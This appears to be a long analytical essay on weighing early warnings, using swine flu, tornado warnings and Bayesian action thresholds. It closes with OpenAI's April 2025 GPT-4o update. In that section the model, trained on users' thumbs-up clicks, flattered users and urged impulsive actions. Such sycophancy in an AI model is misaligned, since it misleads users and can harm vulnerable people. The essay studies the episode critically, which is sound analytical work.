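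After a shooting, hindsight will make a reviewer's worried note about the gunman look clearer than it did when it was one of several hundred. Hindsight can also make a reasonable precaution look foolish if the danger never arrives. An inquiry can reduce this bias by showing experts the original note mixed with others from the same week, without telling them which one mattered. The institution can help by recording how likely it thinks each warning is to be true before anyone knows the answer.

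### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, laboratories tested sick recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and found a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier had died. Blood tests showed that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). David Sencer then directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that had to decide what to recommend.

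Sencer had good reason to worry. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and scientists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. For once there was just enough time to make a vaccine. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for months. Sencer's memo to his superiors argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford consulted a group of leading scientists, who agreed unanimously, and then asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

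Some evidence pointed the other way. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four became ill, all mildly. A study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. One member of the CDC's advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine but store it until the virus reappeared. Hansen and Tickner report that the committee never properly discussed this, although Sencer and a few members talked about it during a break. They feared that people would die while the vaccine was on its way to them. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses when a pandemic arrived.

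The campaign vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks, and the virus did not return. But doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The syndrome seemed to affect one in every 100,000 to 200,000 of them, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December.

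By then the CDC had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The federal health department had spent over $100 million and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and payouts and legal costs probably came to another $100 million. The suspension also covered ordinary flu vaccine, so elderly and sick people had to wait until February for protection against the strain that was circulating. The incoming health secretary dismissed Sencer.

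Officials were trying to prevent a pandemic, which could have cost far more. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion, roughly 17 times the cost of the swine flu campaign. Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Sencer was defending his own decision, but Hansen and Tickner, who had no part in it, also say it was not obviously wrong given what people knew at the time.

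Making the vaccine was easier to justify than injecting it. The roosters created a deadline for production, and unused vaccine would have wasted money without making anyone ill. The case for vaccinating 40 million healthy people before anyone had found a second outbreak depended on how long distribution would take. The government could have shortened that time by sending the vaccine to the states in advance. It could also have set dates to reconsider the decision as evidence came in. Hansen and Tickner recommend such reviews, and Sencer and Millar admit that announcing the campaign as the president's own initiative made it harder to change or stop.

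The campaign began with a false alarm, but officials handled a later alarm quickly and with few resources. In August, several men who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia died of what looked like flu. Investigators found no illness among the men's families, and within two days laboratory tests had ruled out flu. The men had Legionnaires' disease, which was then unknown. Officials also took reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome seriously within weeks, before anyone had shown that the vaccine was to blame. They had set up a system to watch for side effects, and they ended the campaign because of these early reports.

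### Lost benefits and false accusations

Some false alarms harm people by keeping a useful product from them. The FDA approved irradiated bacon in 1963, then withdrew its permission in 1968 after animal studies suggested a danger, and approved no further uses of irradiation until the 1980s. Reviews since then have found irradiated food safe to eat. American officials have estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice the costs, and that treating 10 per cent of poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner reply that cleaner factories could prevent much of the same illness. They are right that a false alarm does less damage when people have a good alternative, but cleaner factories also cost money.

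They also argue that false alarms can bring benefits. The swine flu campaign led to a national disease-tracking system and to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome, and doubts about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. These are real gains, but a government could have paid for the research and the tracking system without vaccinating anyone.

A false alarm about a person can do damage that a later correction cannot repair. In 2001 a baby died unexpectedly at a children's hospital in The Hague, and staff noticed that one nurse, Lucia de Berk, had been on duty during a striking number of deaths and emergencies. People then searched the records for more such cases, and were more willing to call a death suspicious if she had been there. A Dutch court sentenced her to life in prison in 2003. Judges acquitted her in 2010, after experts found that the deaths could have been natural,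 but by then she had spent more than six years in prison.

Her colleagues' worry may have been reasonable, and a hospital should check such a worry, but the way people checked it caused harm. They knew whom they suspected, so they found more evidence against her in records that would otherwise have looked ordinary. A reviewer who reads a user's old conversations after an alarming message, perhaps to decide whether to call the police, can make the same mistake. The hospital could have asked outside doctors to classify the deaths without telling them who had been on duty, much as the Mayo Clinic reviewers judged patients' records without seeing the nurses' scores.

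### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Many people who issue warnings fear that false alarms will destroy trust. Tornado warnings are a good test of this because they are so often wrong. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reported that no tornado had touched down in the warned area after 74 per cent of American warnings over the previous five years. Families' calls under Martha's Rule were false alarms about as often.

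*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect. Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal. They also estimated that the weather service could not save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

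These are large effects, but the study has no data on how people responded to warnings. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can adjust only for measured differences. Most earlier research on hurricanes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect.

Trainor and colleagues came closer to observing behaviour by asking people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, yet they didn't think false alarms were more common than people elsewhere did. They may learn from experience without keeping count, or something else about those counties may explain their behaviour. People also disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm. The weather service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning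 is in effect, but it doesn't tell the public afterwards whether a warning was false. Someone who saw a violent storm pass may well think the warning was right.

An experiment can rule out differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people repeatedly decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the 354 participants showed a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, and warnings worked better when they gave the probability of freezing. Someone told there is a 30 per cent chance of ice has less reason to feel misled when none forms.

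Later work has not settled the question. In 2019 Lim, Liu and Egnoto published surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. But in Nautilus's *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a more recent study, said that a lot of research "hints toward" people becoming more reluctant to respond.

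False alarms probably make people somewhat less likely to respond to later warnings, but much less so than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. An institution shouldn't suppress a well-founded warning only because it fears losing trust, especially as it may also lose trust by failing to warn of a real danger. Explaining afterwards why a warning came to nothing might help, though the tornado research hasn't shown that it does.

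Reviewers at an AI company could react more strongly to false alarms than the public does. A family in Oklahoma may hear a few tornado warnings a year, and can shelter for half an hour with little trouble. A reviewer might read a hundred flagged conversations in a day, nearly all of them harmless, and will probably begin to skim. The tornado studies can't show how soon that happens, but a company could find out by mixing in old conversations it knows were serious and counting how many its reviewers notice.

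### The record of warnings about AI

Nobody has reliably established how often warnings about AI are right. That would take a list of every warning from some period, including those that came to nothing, and enough time to see how they turned out. Venning could get such a list from old journals. AI companies keep most of the equivalent records private, and public collections of AI incidents mainly contain harms that people believe have already happened, so they can't show how many warnings were false.

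Some alarms about AI have been overstated. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and a security company said in a working paper that AI played a part in about 80 per cent of the ransomware attacks they had examined, in which criminals lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Security researchers objected that the paper gave no good evidence for this and treated old malicious software as AI-driven, and MIT took the paper down that autumn. Criminals do use AI, but a company that believed the figure might have spent its security budget on the wrong defences. People probably believed the paper more readily than they would have believed a worried engineer, because it gave a precise number and came from a famous university.

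An earlier warning is harder to judge. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. If the warning was only about GPT-2, it seems to have been a false alarm that did fairly little harm, since outside researchers had to wait only nine months for the full model. As a warning about language models in general, it was right, because people have since used stronger models to produce both spam and fake news.

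Anyone who wants to measure how often AI warnings are right has to write down which system each warning is about, what harm it predicts and by when. Otherwise supporters can say any failed warning just hasn't come true yet, and critics can dismiss a true one too soon. For example, the 1963 warning about the contraceptive pill and heart attacks would have counted as unconfirmed for its first seven years.

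## How strong must a warning be before an institution acts?

Suppose a company plans to launch a new version of its chatbot on Friday. On Wednesday an experienced tester reports that the model plays along when a user seems delusional. Her evidence is a few conversations that worried her, not a failing test score. The company could launch anyway, look into her report, pause the launch or withdraw the model for good. To choose, it has to estimate how likely the defect is to be real and decide whether that is likely enough to justify each response. The numbers in this example are invented, but the method works with any others.

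### From a report to a probability

The company should start with the base rate, which here is the share of comparable models that had such a defect. Suppose it is 2 per cent. The company then needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tester is to make this report if the defect is real than if it isn't. Suppose that is 10.

In 1,000 launches like this one, 20 of the models would have the defect, and the tester would report it in half of them, which makes 10 true warnings. She would also report it in 5 per cent of the 980 models without the defect, which makes 49 false alarms. Of her 59 reports, 10 would be true, so the probability that this one is true is about 17 per cent.

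The general formula, Bayes' rule, uses odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A 2 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives 10 to 49, or a 17 per cent chance.

Although she is a good witness, most of her warnings are wrong because the defect is rare, just as most of the Mayo Clinic nurses' highest worry scores were not followed by a transfer to intensive care. A manager who remembers five false alarms from her for every true one shouldn't conclude that she is bad at her job.

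A company with good records might start instead from the share of past warnings that proved true, as Venning measured for doctors' reports of side effects. That share already reflects the fact that someone gave a warning, so the company would count the tester's report twice if it also multiplied the odds by 10. It should adjust the figure only for whatever makes her warning stronger or weaker than the usual one.

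Now suppose the manager who reads her report is prejudiced against her and uses a likelihood ratio of 5. He ends up at 9 per cent, as if he thought she raised twice as many false alarms as she does. Pettigrew distinguishes several ways to underrate a speaker. The manager may think she isn't honest, that her method is poor, that she applies a good method badly, or that she has seen too little evidence. It helps to find out which, because the company can check most of these, for example by counting her past false alarms or asking how many conversations she read.

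### From a probability to a decision

Whether 17 per cent is enough depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the net loss that the company avoids by acting on a true warning. If the probability of the defect is p, acting saves p × L on average and wastes (1 − p) × C. The saving is larger than the waste when

p > C / (C + L)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. Doctors use an equivalent formula to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the formula to Pauker and Kassirer and calls it one of the most important advances in medical decision-making. The paper adds that doctors haven't used the formula widely because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice.

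L should allow for the chance that a real defect never hurts anyone, so the company must not also lower p for that reason. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about similar double counting, in which the same outcome affects both the probability of a disease and the value of treating it.

Suppose a week's pause, including the work of checking the tester's report, results in a loss of 1 unit if the model is fine. If the defect is real, the pause avoids a net loss of 7 units. The threshold for pausing is then a 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, probability that the defect is real. A fair manager who estimates that probability at 17 per cent pauses the launch, and the prejudiced manager who estimates it at 9 per cent goes ahead. They have the same evidence and the same view of the losses, so the credibility deficit alone has reversed the decision.

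### Inquiry, pause or withdrawal

If the launch were a month away, the company could investigate without a pause. Suppose that this costs 0.1 units and would find the defect in time to fix it. The threshold falls to 0.1/7.1, or about 1.4 per cent. Permanent withdrawal is much more expensive when the model is fine, because users lose a good product forever. If that costs 20 units, the threshold is 20/27, or about 74 per cent. (It is probably higher, because withdrawing a model that the company could have repaired avoids a smaller net loss than 7.)

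| Response | C | Threshold | No report (2%) | One report, underrated (9%) | One report, rated fairly (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 0.1 | 1.4% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pause | 1 | 12.5% | No | No | Yes |
| Permanent withdrawal | 20 | 74% | No | No | No |

One report can therefore justify an inquiry, and sometimes a pause, but it falls far short of justifying a ban. Medicine has a similar staged response. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 model with two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one.

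Each threshold in the table compares a response with doing nothing, so when two thresholds are passed, the company still has to choose between those responses. With a month to go, an inquiry at 17 per cent is worth about 1.1 units on average and a pause about 0.4, because the inquiry catches the defect without delaying a good model. With two days to go, the pause is better because an inquiry alone would finish too late.

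An inquiry is worthwhile at 2 per cent, so the company should have been testing for this defect before anyone complained. But it has hundreds of possible defects and too few people to test for them all, so a report helps it decide where to look first.

Inquiries that take little effort also protect against prejudice. The manager would have to use a likelihood ratio below 0.7 to bring the probability below 1.4 per cent. That would mean treating the tester's warning as evidence that the model is safe, and few people are that prejudiced. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, finds the same reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry even though he isn't certain it can produce knowledge. If the knowledge would be worth 1,000 times the effort, a chance of about one in 1,000 is enough to justify inquiring.

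### A second report

On Thursday a second tester, who hasn't spoken to the first, reports the same defect. If he is equally reliable, the company multiplies the odds by 10 again, which makes them 100 to 49 and raises the probability to about 67 per cent. That is still below the threshold for withdrawal. A third independent report would raise the probability to 95 per cent, although by then the company could probably find and repair the defect.

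Prejudice causes a larger error as reports accumulate. A manager who uses 5 for both testers reaches only 34 per cent, which is 33 percentage points too low. After the first report, his estimate was 8 points too low.

If the second tester is only repeating what the first one told him, the probability stays at 17 per cent. Goldman (2001) proves this in *Experts* using likelihood ratios. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when she is right than when she is wrong. Someone who agrees with her 80 per cent of the time, whether she is right or wrong, adds no evidence, even though he sometimes disagrees.

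The second tester's agreement can add evidence even if he is only partly independent of the first. Suppose he finds no new examples of the defect but reads her conversations critically, and agrees with her in 90 per cent of the cases where she is right and 30 per cent of those where she is wrong. His agreement then multiplies the odds that she is right by 3, which raises the probability from 17 to 38 per cent.

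*When experts disagree* (2006) replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that this matters for judging rumours. Ignoring every repeated warning is certainly a mistake. People choose what to repeat, and a tester who passes on only the warnings that fit what she has seen is exercising some judgement. But she is then more likely to repeat a true warning than a false one, so she passes Goldman's test. An institution can learn a lot by asking each person what they saw themselves and whether they had already heard about the problem.

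Many people also undervalue reports that really are independent. In *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023) asked 60 people to imagine that cash had gone missing at work, with an even chance that somebody had stolen it. One employee, Chris, reported 95 per cent of real thefts, and another, Alan, reported only 15 per cent. Each had a 10 per cent chance of reporting a theft that hadn't happened. Chris's report alone should raise the probability of theft to about 90 per cent, and adding Alan's should raise it to 93. But 34 of the 60 participants did not raise their estimate when Alan agreed with Chris, and the estimates based on both reports were significantly lower than those based on Chris's alone.

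The participants may have thought 15 per cent meant that Alan was usually wrong, when it meant that he usually kept quiet. Managers could easily make the same mistake. If a senior engineer reports a defect and a user then complains vaguely about the same thing, the complaint should make managers slightly more confident that the defect is real, but it may make the whole case feel weaker.

### Publicity and silence

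Publicity makes reports weaker evidence because it encourages people to complain whether or not the harm is real. Suppose that before news coverage, the company had a 50 per cent chance of hearing from users about a real defect and a 5 per cent chance of receiving a report of a defect that didn't exist. The likelihood ratio is 10. After a news story, those chances might rise to 80 and 60 per cent. The ratio falls to 1.3, so a report raises the probability of a real defect from 2 per cent to less than 3 per cent.

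Drug researchers use the term notoriety bias for a rise in side-effect reports that follows publicity. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists media attention and regulators' own warnings among its causes. New Zealand provided an example after its government switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted about six reports of suspected side effects a month before any coverage. In the four months when television news ran stories about patients who felt worse, the average was 79 a month. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24.

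MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a medicine to harm them feel worse or blame it for ordinary symptoms. Those people were not lying, and some may have been seriously ill. Publicity can also bring in true reports from people who hadn't known anyone was collecting them. The totals don't show how many reports came from each group. As with Horizon, complaints made before the story are stronger evidence, but a company can also check later ones for details the story left out. That test is imperfect, because reports of dizziness, which television hadn't mentioned, also rose in New Zealand, although only one of the two statistical analyses found the increase significant.

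Silence should reassure an institution only if people would probably have spoken up. Suppose the probability of a defect is 2 per cent, and the institution has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a report if the defect is real and a 5 per cent chance if it is not. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability of a defect to about 1.1 per cent. If the complaint form is so hard to find that both chances of a report are ten times smaller, a report is still strong evidence, because it is ten times as likely if the defect is real, but silence lowers the probability of a defect only to about 1.9 per cent.

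Even professionals often fail to report harm. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review in which as many as 94 per cent of drug reactions went unreported. It also describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4 per cent of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. If doctors seldom report a reaction this serious, a company can learn very little from how few users report feeling dependent on a chatbot.

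### What another test is worth

The company could run another test before deciding whether to launch. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that information has value only if it changes the decision, and that its value can't exceed the value of complete certainty. At 17 per cent, the company would pause if it had to decide now, with an 83 per cent chance of wasting 1 unit on a model that was fine. Certainty would eliminate that expected waste of 0.83 units, so no test can be worth more than that.

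Suppose an overnight test catches 80 per cent of such defects and wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound models. If the model passes, the probability of a defect falls to about 4 per cent and the company can launch. If it fails, the probability rises to 62 per cent and the company should pause. The test is worth about half a unit, so the company should run it if it costs less than that.

A weaker test could be of no use to the decision. If it catches only 30 per cent of such defects and still fails 10 per cent of sound models, a pass lowers the probability of the defect from 17 to just under 14 per cent. That is still above the 12.5 per cent threshold, so the company should pause whatever the result. A manager's announcement on Thursday night that the model has passed more tests is not a good reason to launch unless those tests were good at finding this particular defect.

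### Watching for a change

After a launch, a company receives complaints every week and has to notice when they become more common. If it reacts to every bad week, it will raise many false alarms, but if it waits for the annual review, it may be months late. Sequential tests avoid this choice by checking the evidence each time more arrives. A well-known one is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

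Suppose the company normally gets four complaints a week about delusional conversations and wants to know if the rate doubles to eight. Each week it subtracts 6, the midpoint, from the number of complaints and adds the result to a running score, which it never lets fall below zero. It investigates when the score reaches 5. If the weekly numbers are 5, 3, 8, 9, 7 and 10, the score goes 0, 0, 2, 5, 6, 10, so the company investigates in the fourth week. This lets it notice a run of moderately bad weeks without waiting for a terrible one. Adding up these scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios, since each week above 6 is evidence that the rate has doubled.

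The company chooses how high to set the alarm. Set at 5, the alarm would detect a doubling after about three weeks on average and go off falsely about once every three years. Set at 10, it would take five or six weeks but go off falsely less than once a century. These figures assume that users complain independently. Real complaints come in clusters, especially after a news story, so false alarms would be more common. A setting of 5 makes sense if the alarm leads only to an inquiry and each week of delay could harm many people. If the alarm automatically switched off the chatbot, a higher setting would be better.

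### Who should decide what a mistake costs?

The company can't determine C and L from evidence about the model, because they depend on how bad each mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that such judgments make ethics part of science. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no hypothesis is certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison should demand more evidence than someone checking that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been, before they detonated the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had explicitly asked how sure they needed to be.

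Jeffrey argued that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a scientist has to decide whether to accept that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis would suit both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead say how probable it is that the vaccine is safe, and let the doctor and the vet make their own decisions.

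Rudner had already considered this reply. He said that a scientist who states that the probability is 17 per cent accepts the hypothesis that it is 17 per cent, and so still has to judge whether the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account of science doesn't look much like ordinary scientific practice. Physics textbooks, for example, state the laws of electromagnetism without saying how probable they are.

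Jeffrey's advice is good for warnings, even if it is doubtful as an account of science. The tester's report is relevant to whether to investigate, pause or withdraw, and each decision has its own threshold. If the assessor writes only "not credible", meaning that 17 per cent is too low for a withdrawal, a colleague may take that as a reason not to investigate. Stating the figure would prevent this misunderstanding.

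But a probability can depend on earlier, unstated judgements about which mistakes are worse. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists also run this risk when they choose methods and classify data, before they reach a conclusion.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists have classified the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times, with different results each time. The paper industry requested the third reading, in 1990. The seven pathologists couldn't agree on some of the slides, so they voted, and their findings led Maine to relax its dioxin rules. Treating every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, which could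 harm public health, while treating every one as cancer may burden industry with needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists couldn't fully solve the problem, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers in other ways.

People who review chatbot conversations also face borderline cases. A user who says the chatbot has chosen him for a mission may be delusional or may be writing a story. If reviewers count every doubtful conversation as fiction, the company will estimate a lower probability of harm, and executives who see only the final figure won't know why. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientific advisers can't avoid value judgements, for practical reasons. Reviewers can at least make theirs visible by reporting two figures, one that counts the doubtful cases as harm and one that doesn't.

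### When different people pay for each mistake

In Douglas's example, needless regulation costs industry money, while too little regulation harms the public. A company that assesses warnings about its own product has a similar conflict of interest. Suppose it bears the whole cost of a pause but only a tenth of the harm from a defect, because most of the harm falls on users and their families. For the company, L is then 0.7, and the threshold for a pause is 59 per cent instead of 12.5 per cent. It would therefore launch despite the tester's report, even if nobody there was prejudiced or dishonest.

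The opposite distortion is also possible. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but who bears only a tenth of the cost of a delay, has a threshold of 1.4 per cent. She would hold back every new model, even those nobody has complained about, and the people who would have benefited from them would lose out. False alarms about individuals can harm outsiders even more. Lucia de Berk spent years in prison because of one, and no hospital's budget would have included that harm.

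C and L should include everyone's losses. Making companies liable for more of the harm would help, because it raises L from their point of view. It would also help if people on both sides agreed on values for C and L before any particular warning arrives, when nobody yet knows which answer will suit them.

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tested a way to estimate this threshold with seven groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors. Each group listed the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act, and each student then divided 100 points among the harms by importance. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of needless action, which is the same calculation as C/(C + L). For isolating someone who might have Covid-19 early in the pandemic, the threshold was 43 per cent.

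The results depended on who took part and how the question was asked. One group would have switched an HIV patient to stronger drugs at a probability of 24 per cent, and another at above 40. On drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups settled on about 50 per cent when they weighed the harms, but students who responded to descriptions of individual patients acted at about 36. The method can't find a uniquely correct threshold, but it shows people where they disagree. No patients took part in the pilot, and Jacobs and colleagues say future research should include them. A company that tried this with only its own staff would probably miss some harms that users would list first.

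### When the numbers are guesses

A company will rarely know that the base rate is 2 per cent or that L is 7, but often it doesn't need to. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to C, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a psychotic episode. At a probability of 17 per cent, a pause is worthwhile if a missed defect would be at least five times as bad as a needless delay. People who can't agree on a figure may well agree about that.

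The company can also try other guesses to see whether the decision changes. If the base rate is only 1 per cent and the likelihood ratio only 5, the probability is about 5 per cent, and an inquiry is still worthwhile. If they are 4 per cent and 20, the probability is about 45 per cent, and withdrawal is still unjustified. Only the decision to pause changes with these guesses. With the other numbers unchanged, a pause is justified only if the likelihood ratio is above 7, and one reasonable manager might choose 6 while another chose 9. Prejudice can affect that choice without being noticed, as in Pettigrew's second story about Cal, so the company should have several people estimate the ratio separately, preferably without knowing who made the report.

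Some people prefer not to use probabilities when the numbers are this uncertain. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of a pause is a loss of 1 and the worst outcome of a launch is a loss of 7, so a company that followed the rule would always pause, even if the chance of a defect were one in a million. Warnings would be useless to it because none could change its decision. Jeffrey calls the rule an unprofitable extreme of caution if people apply it to everything, though he thinks that it suits some situations and that nobody had explained which. Strict versions of the precautionary principle face a similar difficulty.

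A company could instead use a range. A base rate between 1 and 4 per cent, for example, gives a range of 9 to 29 per cent after one report. A range is more honest than a single figure, but people who use one can sometimes expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they decide. A theorem of the mathematician I. J. Good rules this out for people with precise probabilities, but *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people whose probabilities are ranges, given the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. This is hardly a reason to stop investigating, but more evidence may not settle the matter.

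When the range spans the threshold, as 9 to 29 per cent does here, the company can reasonably favour the response that is easier to undo. It can end a pause the following week if the tester turns out to be wrong. If it launches and she was right, it can withdraw the model, but it can't undo the conversations people have already had with it.

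## How were early warnings about chatbots and mental health handled?

In April 2025, OpenAI faced a decision very similar to our invented example of the tester who had a worry two days before a launch. It was about to update GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its account of the episode, OpenAI says such clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to reward agreement. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together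 they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests).

Staff gave different explanations for the fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer, who blamed the standing instructions the update launched with, and the head of model behaviour, who said the company had incorporated user feedback without enough nuance.

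Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the new version's maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered help that a malicious user could exploit, but they also included questions about suicide and health. In A/B tests, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and how much they used it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check".

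The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on their impressions alone. It went ahead and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. On 2 May it said that launching had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other checks. It promised to block future launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good.

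### What employees remembered

The warning seems to have been clearer than OpenAI suggested. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. OpenAI had said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing of a version of ChatGPT, and that some testers were more concerned about its tone and style. But three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in that version. The team thought the model praised users extravagantly and did too much to keep them talking.

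Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy but never recorded it as a reason not to launch. A specific complaint would then have become a vague feeling by the time anyone decided whether to launch.

Users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to this version every day, according to four employees. The share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company.

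OpenAI's rollback reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy but didn't remove it. The company restored a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The March version was better at maths, science and coding than the one before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went on using a sycophantic model.

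### A bad decision or a bad outcome?

OpenAI called the launch a mistake after it had gone wrong, which doesn't prove that the decision was unreasonable at the time. Nobody has published how often its testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. According to Interconnects, "weird models are common in the AI process" and relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. Testers' unease is weak evidence if they feel it about half of all sound models, because it can then be at most twice as likely when a model is faulty. If they feel it about one sound model in 20, it could be up to 20 times as likely when a model is faulty. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, too few to estimate the rate of false alarms even from perfect notes.

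OpenAI could have seen without hindsight, though, that its user data didn't address the testers' concern. People like flattery, so they would probably approve of a sycophantic model at least as much as a sound one. Their approval was therefore no evidence against sycophancy, and might have been weak evidence for it. OpenAI had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks and then treated those clicks as a sign of quality. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. He was right about this launch, but favoring vibe checks would be a poor general rule. The tests deserved little weight here because they couldn't detect the fault that worried the testers. A good test for sycophancy would have deserved more weight than the testers' impressions.

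OpenAI described its choice as launching the update or withholding it, but it could also have taken a few days to ask the testers which conversations bothered them and run those conversations on both the old and new versions. The method was not new, since Anthropic, a rival company, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Such a quick check would have been worthwhile even if the testers were usually wrong. The people deciding treated the lack of numbers as a reason to proceed, as others had with the Challenger launch.

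### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes one of these tests, which checks how a model replies to someone who may be delusional, psychotic or manic.

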